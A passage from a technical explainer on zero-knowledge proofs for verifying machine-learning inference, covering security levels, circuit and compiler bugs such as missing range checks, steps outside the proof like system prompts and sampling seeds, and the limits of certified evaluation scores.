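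Hash collisions are most dangerous for hash-based systems, where a prover who finds one can change part of the witness after committing to it. KZG and inner-product systems use hashes mainly to generate the questions the prover must answer, and Groth16 proofs don't use them. But when the commitment to the weights is a hash, as in Kang and colleagues' design, a collision would let a provider swap models under any of these systems.

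In hash-based systems, the number of positions the verifier must inspect depends on theorems about error-correcting codes, and some stronger versions of these theorems are still conjectures. Relying on a conjecture allows shorter proofs, but recent work has refuted some of these conjectures. Longfellow uses only proven results, and Cascudo and colleagues put its security target at more than 115 bits. A customer who reads "128 bits" in a product description should ask whether the figure depends on a conjecture.

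The security level also falls when a claim depends on many proofs. ZKAUDIT needs up to D + 4T hashes, commitments and proofs for D examples and T training steps, and a failure in any one could invalidate the result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues conclude that, for an overall target of λ bits of security, each part must have (D + 4T)λ bits. With a million examples, 10,000 steps and a target of 128 bits, each part would need about 133 million bits, which no system offers.

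Fortunately, the requirement is much smaller. If each of N parts fails with probability at most 2⁻ᵇ, the chance that at least one fails is at most N · 2⁻ᵇ. To keep this below 2^−λ, each part needs

> b = λ + log₂ N

bits. In the example N is about a million, so each part needs 148 bits instead of 128. The same calculation applies to every proof family. A system that proves a model's 100 layers separately loses about 7 bits. If a provider issues a billion proofs at 128 bits each, 98 bits remain for the claim that none of them is a lucky forgery. The calculation gives no protection against a leaked setup secret, which would compromise all the proofs at once.

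### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could recover s from the public parameters with Shor's algorithm, which solves the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. This would break Groth16 and KZG-based systems even if every participant in the ceremony had deleted their number. Inner-product arguments have no setup secret, but their commitments depend on the same problem being hard, so they would fail too. Hash-based systems would probably survive, since the known quantum attacks on hash functions are much weaker and designers can compensate with longer hashes.

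Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can forge Groth16 proofs. A future one wouldn't make the answers that customers verify today wrong, but it would matter in later disputes about them. A court that receives a Groth16 proof after such machines exist can't tell whether the provider made it when it gave the answer or forged it later, unless a public log or another trustworthy record shows that the proof predates them.

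## Errors in the circuit, the compiler and the verifier

Even with flawless cryptography, a proof shows only that the provider knows values that satisfy the circuit's equations. That those equations describe the declared model is a separate premise, the fourth of the six. Suppose a programmer mistyped the toy circuit's last equation as u + u − y = 0 instead of u + v − y = 0. With the weights (3, 2) and the input (4, 5), a provider could then prove the answer 24 but not the correct answer, 22. The proof system is still sound for this circuit, but the circuit no longer expresses y = w₁a + w₂b.

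A mistake like this shows up quickly because honest answers fail verification. An error that lets false answers pass as well as honest ones is much harder to notice.

### From the trained model to the verification key

Providers usually generate the equations with a compiler, a program that translates the trained model into a circuit. South and colleagues used one such compiler, Zkonduit's EZKL, for their evaluation certificates. According to the security firm Kudelski Security, EZKL converts a model from ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, into a circuit and makes proofs with halo2.

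| Step | Who usually does it | How a user could repeat or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Export the trained model to an ONNX file | Provider | Get a copy of the file with random numbers in place of the weights, and compare its layers with the declared architecture |
| Translate the file into equations | Provider, with a compiler | Run the same version of the compiler on that copy, with the same settings |
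| Derive the keys from the equations | Provider | Run the key generation with the same public parameters, and compare the verification keys |
| Check proofs against the key | User, with a verifier program | Build the verifier from its source code |

The user can repeat the translation without the secret weights only if the equations don't depend on them. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that EZKL keeps the weights among the provider's secret values, so two models with the same layout and settings should give the same circuit. If a provider writes the weights into the equations as constants, the key depends on them, and only someone who has the weights can recompute it. The provider must also publish the settings, such as the number format and the table sizes.

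Key generation has a random part, which creates the public parameters, and a deterministic part, which derives the keys for one circuit, as Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*. The user can repeat the deterministic part and should get the same verification key. With Groth16, the user also has to check the record of the circuit's own ceremony. This work needs a large machine because proving keys are big, but an auditor could do it once and publish a hash of the verification key for everyone else.

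A user who accepts the key from the provider trusts the provider to have compiled the circuit correctly. The key is a few kilobytes long, and reading it does not reveal that an equation is missing. A provider that left one out on purpose could forge proofs without any setup secret, and could call the omission a bug if someone discovered it.

Having the right key doesn't help if the verifier program doesn't enforce its use. Google's *Reviews* page for Longfellow reports that the security firm Trail of Bits gave a "High" rating to the library's failure to check the circuit's hash each time it verifies a proof. Google responds that the check is slow and that a proper verifier should do it once, at startup. That is reasonable, but it leaves the check to whoever builds the verifier. Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) lists a similar fault in SP1, a system that proves the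 execution of ordinary programs. SP1 combines many inner proofs into one, and its verifiers accepted proofs that relied on an untrusted list of keys for the inner ones. Neither system is specific to machine learning.

### A missing range check

A circuit can add and multiply but has no direct way to divide whole numbers and drop the remainder. Suppose it stores every number in tenths. The sum 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37 becomes 4 · 7 + 3 · 3 = 37, which counts hundredths. To get back to tenths, the provider's software divides 37 by 10 outside the circuit and adds the quotient q and the remainder r to the witness. The circuit then checks that

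> 37 = 10q + r

The right values are q = 3 and r = 7, but q = 2 and r = 17 also satisfy 37 = 10q + r. The circuit needs a range check, a constraint that forces r to be between 0 and 9. Without it, the provider can choose any q, compute a matching r and carry the wrong q into the next layer. It can prove almost any answer by doing this at the last division before the output. The commitment to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the weights in the witness are still the committed ones.

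The circuit must also limit q, because arithmetic in a finite field wraps around. With a prime of 101, q = 34 and r = 0 pass if the circuit checks only r, since 10 · 34 is 340, which is 37 more than three times 101. If q and r both lie between 0 and 9, then 10q + r is at most 99, so nothing wraps around and only q = 3 and r = 7 pass.

Programmers overlook such constraints because they have to write both the instructions for computing the witness and the equations that check it. As Chaliasos and colleagues point out, a malicious prover can ignore the instructions, so only the equations give any protection. The provider's unmodified software always computes r = 7, so tests that run only this software pass whether or not the range check exists.

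This fault occurs in practice. In an audit of zkEmail, software for proving facts about emails, yAcademy recommended adding a missing range check on the "mod" bits, which hold the remainder of a division. Another project had already fixed the same fault, but zkEmail's code didn't include the fix. Xue and colleagues examined circomlib-ml, a frequently cited public library of neural-network circuits, and called it "toy-level and under-constrained" because it omits checks needed for soundness.

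### Removing checks to save time

Neural networks need this kind of division almost everywhere, because the circuit rescales its results after every layer. Xue and colleagues studied the checks that two compilers, EZKL and zkml, add. The zkml compiler, which shares its name with the field, reads models in the TFLite format. Both compilers limit remainders and intermediate results to fixed ranges, and use tables for non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. EZKL also splits values into digits, in base 16,384 by default, and checks the range of each digit.

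The checks compute nothing, but they slow down proving. Many are redundant because compilers build circuits from ready-made blocks, and each block includes every check it would need on its own. In one zkml circuit, a table already limited a value to between 0 and 128, but a later block still checked that it was between 0 and 256.

Deleting redundant checks by hand is risky because two checks can each be redundant only while the other remains. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Each check follows from the equation and the other check. An engineer who considered them separately might delete both, and the circuit would then accept x = −5 and y = 15.

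Xue and colleagues built a tool that avoids this mistake. It computes which values each variable can take and records which constraints establish each limit. It then goes through the checks one at a time, deleting a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it without circular reasoning. In the example, it would delete the check on x and then keep the check on y.

The researchers tried the tool on seven types of network, from a simple digit recogniser to a small transformer. They compiled six with both EZKL and zkml, and the seventh with EZKL alone. The circuits had between 6,300 and 25.3 million constraints. On average, the tool removed 25.5 per cent of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4 per cent.

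The largest reductions in constraints and in proving time came from different circuits. A zkml circuit for a recurrent language model lost 48.7 per cent of its constraints and took 43.7 per cent less time to prove. EZKL's circuit for the transformer BERT-tiny lost only 24.9 per cent of its constraints, but its proving time fell by 72.8 per cent, from about 80 minutes of processor time to 22. In halo2, proving time depends mainly on how many columns of values and how many different table lookups the circuit has, so deleting constraints may save little. EZKL's circuit for the image classifier MobileNet-v2 lost 22.8 per cent of its constraints but only 4.1 per cent of its proving time.

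Xue and colleagues base their soundness argument on the reduced circuit accepting exactly the same witnesses as the original. They formalised the argument in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which also checks a certificate for each set of deleted constraints. The argument covers the types of constraint for which the tool has rules, and the tool keeps any check that those rules can't show to be redundant. The argument doesn't establish that the original circuit was correct. If the compiler omitted the range check on r, the reduced circuit lacks it too, and the certificate is still valid. The argument also doesn't cover the proof system's cryptography.

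As an extra precaution, Xue and colleagues ran 362 billion tests, each changing a single value in an honest witness so that it violated a deleted check. The reduced circuit rejected all of them. These tests are weaker than their number suggests. In the division example, changing only r, from 7 to 10, breaks 37 = 10q + r, so the circuit rejects the change even without a range check. Only a joint change, such as to q = 2 and r = 17, would reveal that the range check is missing. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover joint changes, and they rely on the mathematical proof for security.

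The reduced circuit also has a new verification key, so a user who recompiles the model with ordinary EZKL will get a different key from the provider's. To tell a careful reduction from a malicious one, the user must run the reduction tool as well or check its certificate against the original circuit.

### Audits of EZKL and related software

Trail of Bits reviewed EZKL in March 2025 and put 11 weeks of work into it. Its catalogue entry, *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025), doesn't list the number of findings, their severities or any fixes. EZKL's *Security* page states that the software "has not been audited", but the page presumably predates the review. A customer whose provider says EZKL "has had an audit" should therefore ask for the full report and check which version it covers and whether the provider uses a version with any fixes.

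According to the same page, under-constrained circuits could let false proofs through, and a compiler should become less prone to this error than people who write circuits by hand. A good compiler repeats correct patterns reliably, but a faulty pattern in a compiler introduces the same fault into every model that uses that pattern.

Trail of Bits' *Axiom Halo2 Libraries* (2023) gives a better sense of what such reviews find. Axiom's libraries are building blocks for halo2 circuits, and the review identified 29 issues in them, of which 3 were high severity, 6 medium, 7 low, 12 informational and 1 undetermined. One of the high-severity issues was an under-constrained circuit. A medium one was the risk that finished versions of the software would leave an inner product unconstrained. An inner product is a sum of products such as w₁a + w₂b, the most common operation in a neural network. Trail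 of Bits' *A deep dive into Axiom’s Halo2 circuits* (2025) says that several of the bugs could have broken the system's security and that Axiom acted on the recommendations. Axiom's libraries aren't for machine learning, so the counts aren't evidence about EZKL, but programmers who build ML circuits on halo2 could easily make the same kinds of mistake.

Halo2 itself has had a soundness bug. According to zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Query Collision Bug in Halo2*, it could occur in unusual circuits that query the same polynomial at the same point more than once. The teams behind three versions of halo2 have patched it, and zkSecurity knows of no circuit in live use that it affected. Recompiling a model and comparing the keys would not have revealed this bug, because it was in the proof system's code, not in the equations.

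The largest published collection of such faults isn't specific to machine learning either. Chaliasos and colleagues gathered 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from 2018 to 2024, mostly from 107 audit reports and 16 public disclosures. They sort them into four layers:

- the circuit
- the frontend, which compiles the circuit and computes the witness
- the backend, which contains the proof system with its keys, prover and verifier
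- the integration layer, meaning the application around the proofs

They consider under-constrained circuits one of the most pressing problems, along with ordinary programming mistakes in every layer and errors in the proof systems. The collection can't show how often each layer fails, because auditors examine only the parts that clients ask them to.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Like ordinary testing, ordinary fuzzing does not detect missing constraints, because the software under test always computes an honest witness.

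*Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by combining two honest runs. Its tool, LIEZZ, generates a small program, runs it on two inputs that give different outputs, and builds a witness from the input of one run, the output of the other, and a mix of intermediate values from both. The same input always gives the same output in these programs, so the combined witness must be false, and a correct circuit will reject it. In one case, a routine in the circuit language Noir computed a point on an elliptic curve and a flag showing whether it was one special point. No constraint linked the flag to the point's coordinates, so a dishonest prover could set the flag freely and change the program's output.

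LIEZZ found 13 bugs in Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir, four toolchains for writing circuits. Seven of them affected soundness, and one of those seven earned a $70,000 bounty. An earlier tool that uses only honest runs, given the same testing budget, found none of the soundness failures that LIEZZ exposed with false witnesses.

These are general-purpose toolchains, and the method would need changes to work well on ML compilers because every value in a combined witness comes from an honest run. In the division example, r never exceeds 9 in an honest run, so LIEZZ would never try r = 17 and would not detect the missing range check. A fuzzer for ML circuits would have to pick values outside the permitted range and then adjust the other values so that the circuit's constraints still hold.

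Errors can also make a circuit too strict. *zkFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that looks for both under-constrained circuits and over-constrained ones, which reject valid witnesses. An over-constrained circuit doesn't help a provider cheat, but it could prevent an honest provider from proving a correct output. If the audit contract treats a missing proof as a failed audit, the provider could lose its deposit because of a compiler bug.

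Another approach is to run the same program on several systems and compare the results. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) does this with zkVMs, the type of system that includes SP1. The paper's tool found seven new bugs in three zkVMs. Each bug either made valid programs impossible to prove or made the system run a program incorrectly. None of the seven led to an accepted false proof, although the tool reproduced a known soundness bug in a fourth zkVM. The tests used general programs and Ethereum blocks. A provider that ran a neural network in a zkVM would depend on the same software, but the study doesn't measure how reliable that would be.

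Some of the most serious recent faults were in verifiers. OtterSec found data missing from the hash in six systems, including Expander. Expander's verifier left the public inputs out of the hash that generates the questions, so a dishonest prover could learn the questions first and then choose inputs that made a false claim pass. This attack works even if every equation in the circuit is right. The developers of all six systems fixed the fault between October 2025 and March 2026. OtterSec partly blames academic papers, which usually describe a dialogue between prover and verifier and leave programmers to work out what the hash must include.

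The closest case to a false evaluation certificate comes from quantum computing. Google published a zero-knowledge proof of how well a quantum circuit performs. Trail of Bits found programming errors in Google's code for the proof and used them to forge a proof of better performance than Google's. A provider that found similar errors in the software behind an evaluation certificate could claim a score its model never reached.

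### How much the remedies help

Independent compilation is the best protection against a dishonest provider. It requires only that the provider publish the model's layout, the compiler version and the settings, and that somebody with a large enough machine repeat the compilation. But it can't reveal a bug in the compiler, because whoever repeats the compilation will run the same faulty compiler and get the same faulty key.

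Reproducible builds let users confirm that the compiler and verifier they downloaded match the source code that auditors read. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program file. This check doesn't catch mistakes in the source code that the auditors missed.

A customer could also demand two proofs of each answer, made with different compilers. The provider would then need a fault in both compilers to cheat. Making two proofs would take roughly twice the computation, and compilers that round numbers differently might disagree about an honest answer. EZKL and zkml both produce circuits for halo2, so a bug in halo2 could affect both proofs. Separately written systems can also share a mistake, as in OtterSec's six examples. Comparing several systems is probably more useful to developers looking for bugs than to customers who want protection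 from a particular provider.

Formal verification is the only one of these remedies that can rule out missing constraints altogether. It uses mathematical proof to show that software has a stated property. One method is a determinism check, which tests whether the inputs allow only one output. For a secret model, the inputs include the weights. The check would reject the equation 37 = 10q + r without its range checks, because q could be 2 or 3. Veridise's *Tool Engagement Report* (2026) describes a review of the zkVM ZKsync Airbender that used such checks on selected parts. Veridise also used fuzzing and manually reviewed areas that the automated tools didn't fully cover.

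A determinism check would not catch the typing error u + u − y = 0, because that circuit also allows exactly one output for each input, though the wrong one. To catch it, someone must write down precisely what the model should compute, including how it rounds, and prove that the circuit does the same. Even then, the proof covers only the chosen property. The developers of SP1 and their partners formally verified that the core of a newer version accepts no false proofs of individual instructions. They didn't verify that it can prove every valid program, and zkvmBlast reports that the core failed on a valid jump instruction.

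Neural networks should be easier to verify than general programs in one respect, because they repeat a few types of operation many times. Verifying each ready-made block once would cover most of the circuit for many models, leaving the connections between blocks to be verified. The savings that Xue and colleagues found make this harder because they remove checks from some blocks, which are then safe only when connected to blocks that perform those checks.

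For now, a customer can insist on a circuit that a third party has compiled from the published architecture, using a compiler version that auditors have examined. The customer then relies on the compiler's developers and auditors instead of the provider. They can also make mistakes, but they usually have less to gain from a false answer.

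## Steps outside the circuit

The fifth premise is that the provider carried out the steps outside the circuit honestly. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chatbot whether their policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer runs a committed model, an independent party has compiled its circuit correctly, and every answer comes with a proof. The chatbot still does a lot of work that the proof doesn't cover.

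| Step | What happens in the example | Does a typical proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The insurer puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the question | No |
| Retrieval | A search program adds passages from the policy | No |
| Tokenisation | A program cuts the combined text into numbered tokens | No, but anyone who has the text can repeat it |
| Forward pass | The model computes a score for every possible next token | Yes |
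| Token choice | The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again | Sometimes |
| Tool call | The model asks for the customer's payment record, and the software fetches it | No |
| Output filter | Another program checks the answer and may block it | No |
| Delivery | The insurer's app displays the answer | No, but the customer can compare it with the proved text |

### Where the proof starts and ends

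*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof system for GPT-2, a small language model whose weights are public. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Its circuit starts after this step and takes the embeddings as public input. Anyone can check GPT-2's embeddings against the published weights, but if a provider kept its embedding table secret, the customer couldn't tell whether the embeddings in the proof belonged to their question or to a different one.

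Two other systems deal with this. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 adapted for proofs. It relies on a public hash for each token's embedding, and the proof shows that the embeddings match these hashes. *NanoZK* includes the lookup in its chain of layer proofs and ties it to the committed weights.

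The customer still has to run the public tokeniser and compare the result with the tokens in the proof, to rule out an unusual split of the text. The word "uncovered", for example, might be one token or two ("un" and "covered"), and a model may respond differently to each.

At the other end, *NanoZK*'s proof of the last layer stops at the scores. Wang lists a sampling module, which chooses the next token, as part of DeepSeek's pipeline but describes no proof for it. ZK-DeepSeek does have a proof for sorting a list and selecting from it, used to decide which parts of the model to run, and Wang could perhaps adapt it to tokens. The equations that Qu and colleagues list for GPT-2's layers also omit the choice of token. If a proof stops at the scores, the customer can find the highest one and check that the provider chose that token. But the provider must then reveal the scores, which give away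 more about its secret weights than the text alone.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the whole sequence of tokens generated by GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3, and describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. According to an unofficial copy of the README for the *DeepProve* software, the proof runs from the token embeddings to the choice of the highest-scoring next token.

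South and colleagues make a separate proof for each generated token. The customer has to check that each proof's input consists of the original prompt and all the tokens generated so far. Otherwise, a provider could assemble an answer from valid proofs about different texts.

### Hidden instructions, documents and filters

Everything the model reads is part of the input x. If customers could see all of x, they could read the insurer's instructions and judge them. Companies often keep such instructions secret, so the hidden text has to become part of the witness. The proof then shows only that the committed weights, the customer's question and some hidden text produce the answer.

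This is a much weaker statement. In the toy model with committed weights (3, 2), if the customer chooses a = 4 and the provider secretly chooses b, the provider can prove an output of 12, 14, 16 or any higher even number. A language model gives the provider similar freedom, since the hidden text "Tell the customer that the policy excludes burst pipes" will usually produce that answer.

The insurer can remove this freedom by committing to the hidden text before it sees any questions. It then can't write new instructions for each customer, although the committed instructions may still be unfair to all customers. An auditor could read the instructions in confidence. The tests behind the evaluation certificate should also use the same hidden text, because instructions may make an otherwise polite and accurate model rude and inaccurate.

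The documents retrieved depend on the question, so the insurer can't commit to a selection in advance. It could commit to its whole collection and show, with a short list of hashes like those used in public logs, that each passage comes from it. This would rule out invented passages, but not a search that skips the paragraph on burst pipes. The insurer would also have to prove that it ran the search correctly, or show customers the passages and let them consult the full policy.

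When the model calls a tool, the tool's reply becomes input for the next forward pass. If the payment record wrongly shows that the customer missed a premium, the model may correctly conclude that the policy has lapsed, and the proof will still verify. Proving a tool's work can also be harder than proving the model's. South and colleagues discuss HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs and the tester runs them. To certify a score without revealing the programs, the provider would have to prove that it generated every token in the right order and that each program ran correctly.

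Output filters complicate audits. If a filter rightly blocks an answer and the contract counts every missing proof as a failure, an honest provider loses its deposit. If the contract makes an exception for filtered answers, a dishonest provider can blame the filter whenever it can't prove an answer. The provider could instead commit to the filter and prove that the filter rejected the answer. Many filters are small models, so the same kind of proof would work, though the provider would also have to prove that its model produced the blocked answer.

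The insurer usually supplies the app, and a dishonest app could display "proof verified" next to any text. Customers therefore need a verifier program from someone else, and they have to compare the displayed answer with the one in the proof.

### Rounding differences

Even within the forward pass, the proved computation may differ slightly from the one that produced the answer. Services usually run models on graphics processors in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 added from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down to 100 both times. In the order 0.4 + 0.4 + 100, the sum is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can change with the workload.

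Circuits mostly use fixed-point integers, such as the tenths in the earlier division example. Qu and colleagues say that their system, like most other zkML systems, can't directly prove floating-point inference. A circuit can imitate floating-point arithmetic, but they report that an earlier system needed thousands of constraints for operations such as division.

A small difference in the scores can change the answer. Suppose the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", and its last layer receives the values 0.44 and 0.36. The score for "yes" uses the weights 0.7 and 0.2, and the score for "no" uses 0.2 and 0.8. The circuit rounds the two values to tenths, so both become 0.4.

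| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.380 | 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.376 | yes |
| Circuit | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.40 | no |

Real circuits round much more finely, but a model that writes hundreds of tokens per answer will sometimes produce scores that are even closer together. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it. An honest provider could not then prove the answer it gave.

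The cleanest solution is to serve exactly the computation that the circuit describes. Integer sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so different machines can give identical results. The service must also round at the same points as the circuit. Rounding halves up, a program that halves 5 twice gets 3 and then 2, but one that divides 5 by 4 and rounds once gets 1. Qu and colleagues merge neighbouring roundings in this way to save proving time, and they show that the merged result is never further from the exact value than the result of rounding separately. Two circuits made from the same weights can therefore give different outputs, and the verification key, rather than the commitment to the weights, determines which circuit the customer gets.

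### How much accuracy the integers cost

A customer of such a service gets the quantised model, so the evaluation certificate has to be for that version, and the customer bears any loss of accuracy. Researchers usually measure this loss by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Qu and colleagues used 16-bit integers and found that GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 29.5, from 41.3 to 41.7 and from 48.4 to 48.7 on three collections of texts, increases of 0.6 to 1 per cent. *NanoZK* lists the loss for zkGPT as roughly 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, perhaps because Qu and colleagues describe the increases as less than 0.5, meaning points, not per cent.

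*NanoZK* reports that its method of replacing non-linear functions with tables of 65,536 entries changed perplexity by less than 0.01 per cent on three models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. The choice of approximation matters, since using a simple polynomial instead of the tables more than doubled the perplexity.

Gailly and colleagues claim that DeepProve loses no significant accuracy. Wang gives no accuracy figure for ZK-DeepSeek, although the conversion changed the model considerably. It replaced all floating-point numbers with integers of up to 64 bits, which increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes, and it approximated extreme values that occur less than 0.01 per cent of the time. In a model with 671 billion weights, 0.01 per cent is 67 million, and rare large weights can have a disproportionate effect.

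Accuracy also conflicts with saving resources. South and colleagues can calibrate their circuits for either, and they chose to save resources for large models.

Perplexity is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show how often the highest-scoring token changes. A provider that serves floating-point answers but proves them with integer arithmetic needs to know this, because one changed token is enough to fail a strict audit.

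### Tolerance

The provider can ask for a tolerance instead of serving the integer version. South and colleagues let a provider pass an audit if it can reproduce the disputed output "within accuracy bounds". For a language model, the rule might require the served token's score in the circuit to be within 0.05 of the highest score. In the example above, "yes" scores 0.36 and "no" scores 0.40, so an honest provider that answered "yes" would pass.

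A provider that used a cheaper model and happened to get "yes" would also pass. The rule accepts any choice within the margin, whether the difference comes from rounding or from a different model. This is why most answers from 8-bit copies passed Guo and colleagues' audits, which also have to allow for rounding.

A provider can also use the margin to steer an answer while running the right model. Suppose one token in ten has an acceptable alternative. A 300-token answer then gives the provider about 30 free choices, enough for about 2³⁰, or a billion, different texts. Most would differ only in style, but a single choice between "yes" and "no" could decide the customer's claim.

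A stricter contract could limit how often the served token differs from the highest-scoring one. Honest rounding should cause few such differences, and a substitute model would probably cause more. But the auditor would have to measure how often honest rounding causes them on the provider's hardware, and a provider that steered only one important token per answer would still stay below the limit.

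### Who draws the random numbers

Many services convert the scores into probabilities and choose a token at random according to them, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring token. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 95 per cent and "no" has 5 per cent, the software draws a number r between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if r is below 0.95.

If the circuit accepts any r, the insurer can set r to 0.97 and prove "no". It can choose r this way for every token. Since the model gives almost every token some probability, however small, the insurer could prove nearly any text.

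Software normally computes all the values of r from one starting number, the seed. If the circuit includes this calculation, the insurer can no longer choose each r freely, but it can try different seeds until it gets the answer it wants. An answer with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so "no", with probability 0.05, takes 20. With 45 attempts, the insurer has a 90 per cent chance of getting "no" at least once, because 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.90. The proof it then delivers is valid, but it shows only that the model could have given this answer.

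Always choosing the highest-scoring token, as DeepProve's README describes, avoids the problem but makes the output less varied. Some models, however, depend on randomness. South and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, which turns an image into a point in an abstract space, with some random noise, and then turns the point back into an image. They proved only the second half, leaving out the random step. A provider generating images this way could try many points and keep the image it preferred.

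The provider could instead commit to a secret seed before serving anyone. For each token, the circuit would compute r by hashing the seed, the customer's question and the token's position. The provider couldn't redraw r, and customers couldn't predict it. But a provider that knows some questions in advance, such as those of a public benchmark, could try thousands of seeds on them and commit to the one with the best score. The hash also mustn't include anything the provider can vary later, such as a request number. The hidden instructions must be fixed in advance too, because adding even a harmless word to them changes the probabilities and perhaps the answer.

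The customer and the provider can also derive the seed together. The provider commits to a random number, the customer replies with another, and the seed is their sum. With single digits, only the last digit of the sum is kept, so if the provider commits to 7 and the customer sends 5, the seed is 2. As long as either of them chooses at random, the other can't control the result. Franzese and colleagues' record of questions and answers starts with a similar exchange.

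The provider learns the seed first, though, so if it dislikes the answer, it can pretend that the connection failed. The contract should therefore count a broken exchange as a failed audit, or require the next attempt to use the same numbers. The customer's number has to come from software that the provider doesn't control. A customer and a provider who work together can agree on both numbers beforehand, so convincing an outsider, such as a court, would require a public source of randomness that neither can influence.

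Both methods also depend on the server and the circuit doing the same arithmetic. If r is 0.9499 and the probability of "yes" is 0.9500 on the server but 0.9498 in the circuit, the same seed produces "yes" for the customer and "no" in the proof.

### Whether the input is genuine

Lagrange, the company that develops DeepProve, says its system proves that "the output Y came from running the model on input X". The proof doesn't show where X came from. Suppose the customer uploads a photograph of a damaged kitchen, and the insurer's model estimates the damage at $8,000. The proof shows that the committed model gave this estimate for this image, but the photograph might show somebody else's kitchen, or an image generator might have made it.

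Digital signatures can help show where an input came from. A camera can contain a secret key and sign a hash of each photograph as it takes it. The insurer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and makes sure that the signed photograph is the one in the proof. The insurer still has to trust the manufacturer to put keys only in genuine cameras and to protect them from extraction. The signature would also be valid if the customer pointed the camera at a screen showing a flooded kitchen. For a blood test, the laboratory could sign the result, but a hospital would have to trust the laboratory's instruments, staff and labelling of samples.

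Preparing the input can also invalidate its signature. Software usually shrinks a photograph before the model processes it, and the camera's signature doesn't match the smaller copy. A verifier who has the original can check its signature and repeat the shrinking, but if the original is private, the proof has to cover both steps. The same applies to audio. South and colleagues extend their assumption of a public tokeniser to audio processing, which is reasonable as long as the verifier is allowed to hear the recording.

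Sometimes the provider has a reason to change the input. An insurer could run its model on a photograph showing less damage and present a valid proof of a lower estimate. The customer can detect this if the proof's input is public, and can convince others if both sides signed the original request.

These systems do not hide the customer's question or photograph from the provider. Their "zero knowledge" property protects the provider's weights. *NanoZK* can also keep the input secret from an outside auditor, but the provider still sees it, as with any ordinary chatbot.

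To hide the input from the provider as well, the customer needs other techniques, such as secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute an answer together without any of them seeing the whole input. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also uses such techniques to check the model. In one of its protocols, the user adds extra tokens at random positions in the prompt to test whether the provider ran the specified model. This presumably works because a provider that can't read the prompt can't tell which tokens are the test. As *NanoZK* notes, multi-party computation requires that the parties don't collude, so customers must trust the companies running it not to pool what they know.

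## Certified evaluation results and what they can hide

The sixth premise is that the reported evaluation measures what matters. Suppose the insurer's commitments are valid, its circuit is correct, and every answer comes from the committed model. The insurer also publishes an evaluation certificate, which proves that this model decided 95 per cent of a set of test claims correctly. The certificate doesn't prove that the model will probably decide a customer's own claim correctly. Researchers have built models that could earn such a certificate and then get most new cases wrong.

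### How a provider builds a certificate

A certificate starts with one proof of inference for each test item. In South and colleagues' design, each proof contains the output and the hash of the weights. The provider must then turn thousands of these proofs into one published result.

The simplest way to certify an evaluation result is to publish all the proofs in a single file, together with the verification key. The user checks every proof and confirms that they all contain the same weight hash and that the inputs are exactly the items in the test set, with none missing or repeated. The user then counts how many outputs match the correct answers. This takes so little extra software that users can write it themselves. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each proof takes about 0.02 seconds to check, and the whole file is smaller than 100 megabytes.

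The bundle reveals every output, so a competitor could train a copycat model on them. But outsiders can also use the outputs to look for problems the provider didn't report. For example, if a face-recognition company certifies a high overall accuracy, anyone with the bundle can check whether the model works much better on white and male faces than on others.

A provider that wants to keep the outputs secret can make a further proof, whose circuit checks all the individual proofs, compares the outputs with the correct answers and publishes only the score. (A standard circuit that only merges the proofs would still publish every output.) Customers who see only the score can't look for bias themselves and depend on the provider to make another certificate. As a compromise, the circuit could publish a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each category for each of the others.

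This privacy requires trusting more code. The counting now happens inside a circuit, and the provider needs a different one for each type of output and each measure of performance. If a circuit's author forgot to require the same weight hash in every proof, the provider could switch models between test items. Somebody has to audit each of these circuits as carefully as the model's own.

South and colleagues demonstrated their system on eight models. Three were classical statistical models (a linear regression, a support vector machine and a random forest), and the rest were small neural networks: two digit recognisers, the image-producing half of an autoencoder, a recurrent network and the language model nanoGPT. The largest had about 1.1 million weights. With one proof per token, made one after another, a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take about 77 hours to prove. Newer systems such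 as *zkLLMPoT* are much faster, and as proofs take less computation, interpreting the score becomes a harder problem than proving it.

### What a proved score leaves open

South and colleagues admit that a provider could train a model specifically for a set of benchmarks and then faithfully serve it. The model would pass every check and still be bad at everything else. This is possible because the proof covers only the test items. If S is the test set and t is the highest acceptable error rate, the difference is this:

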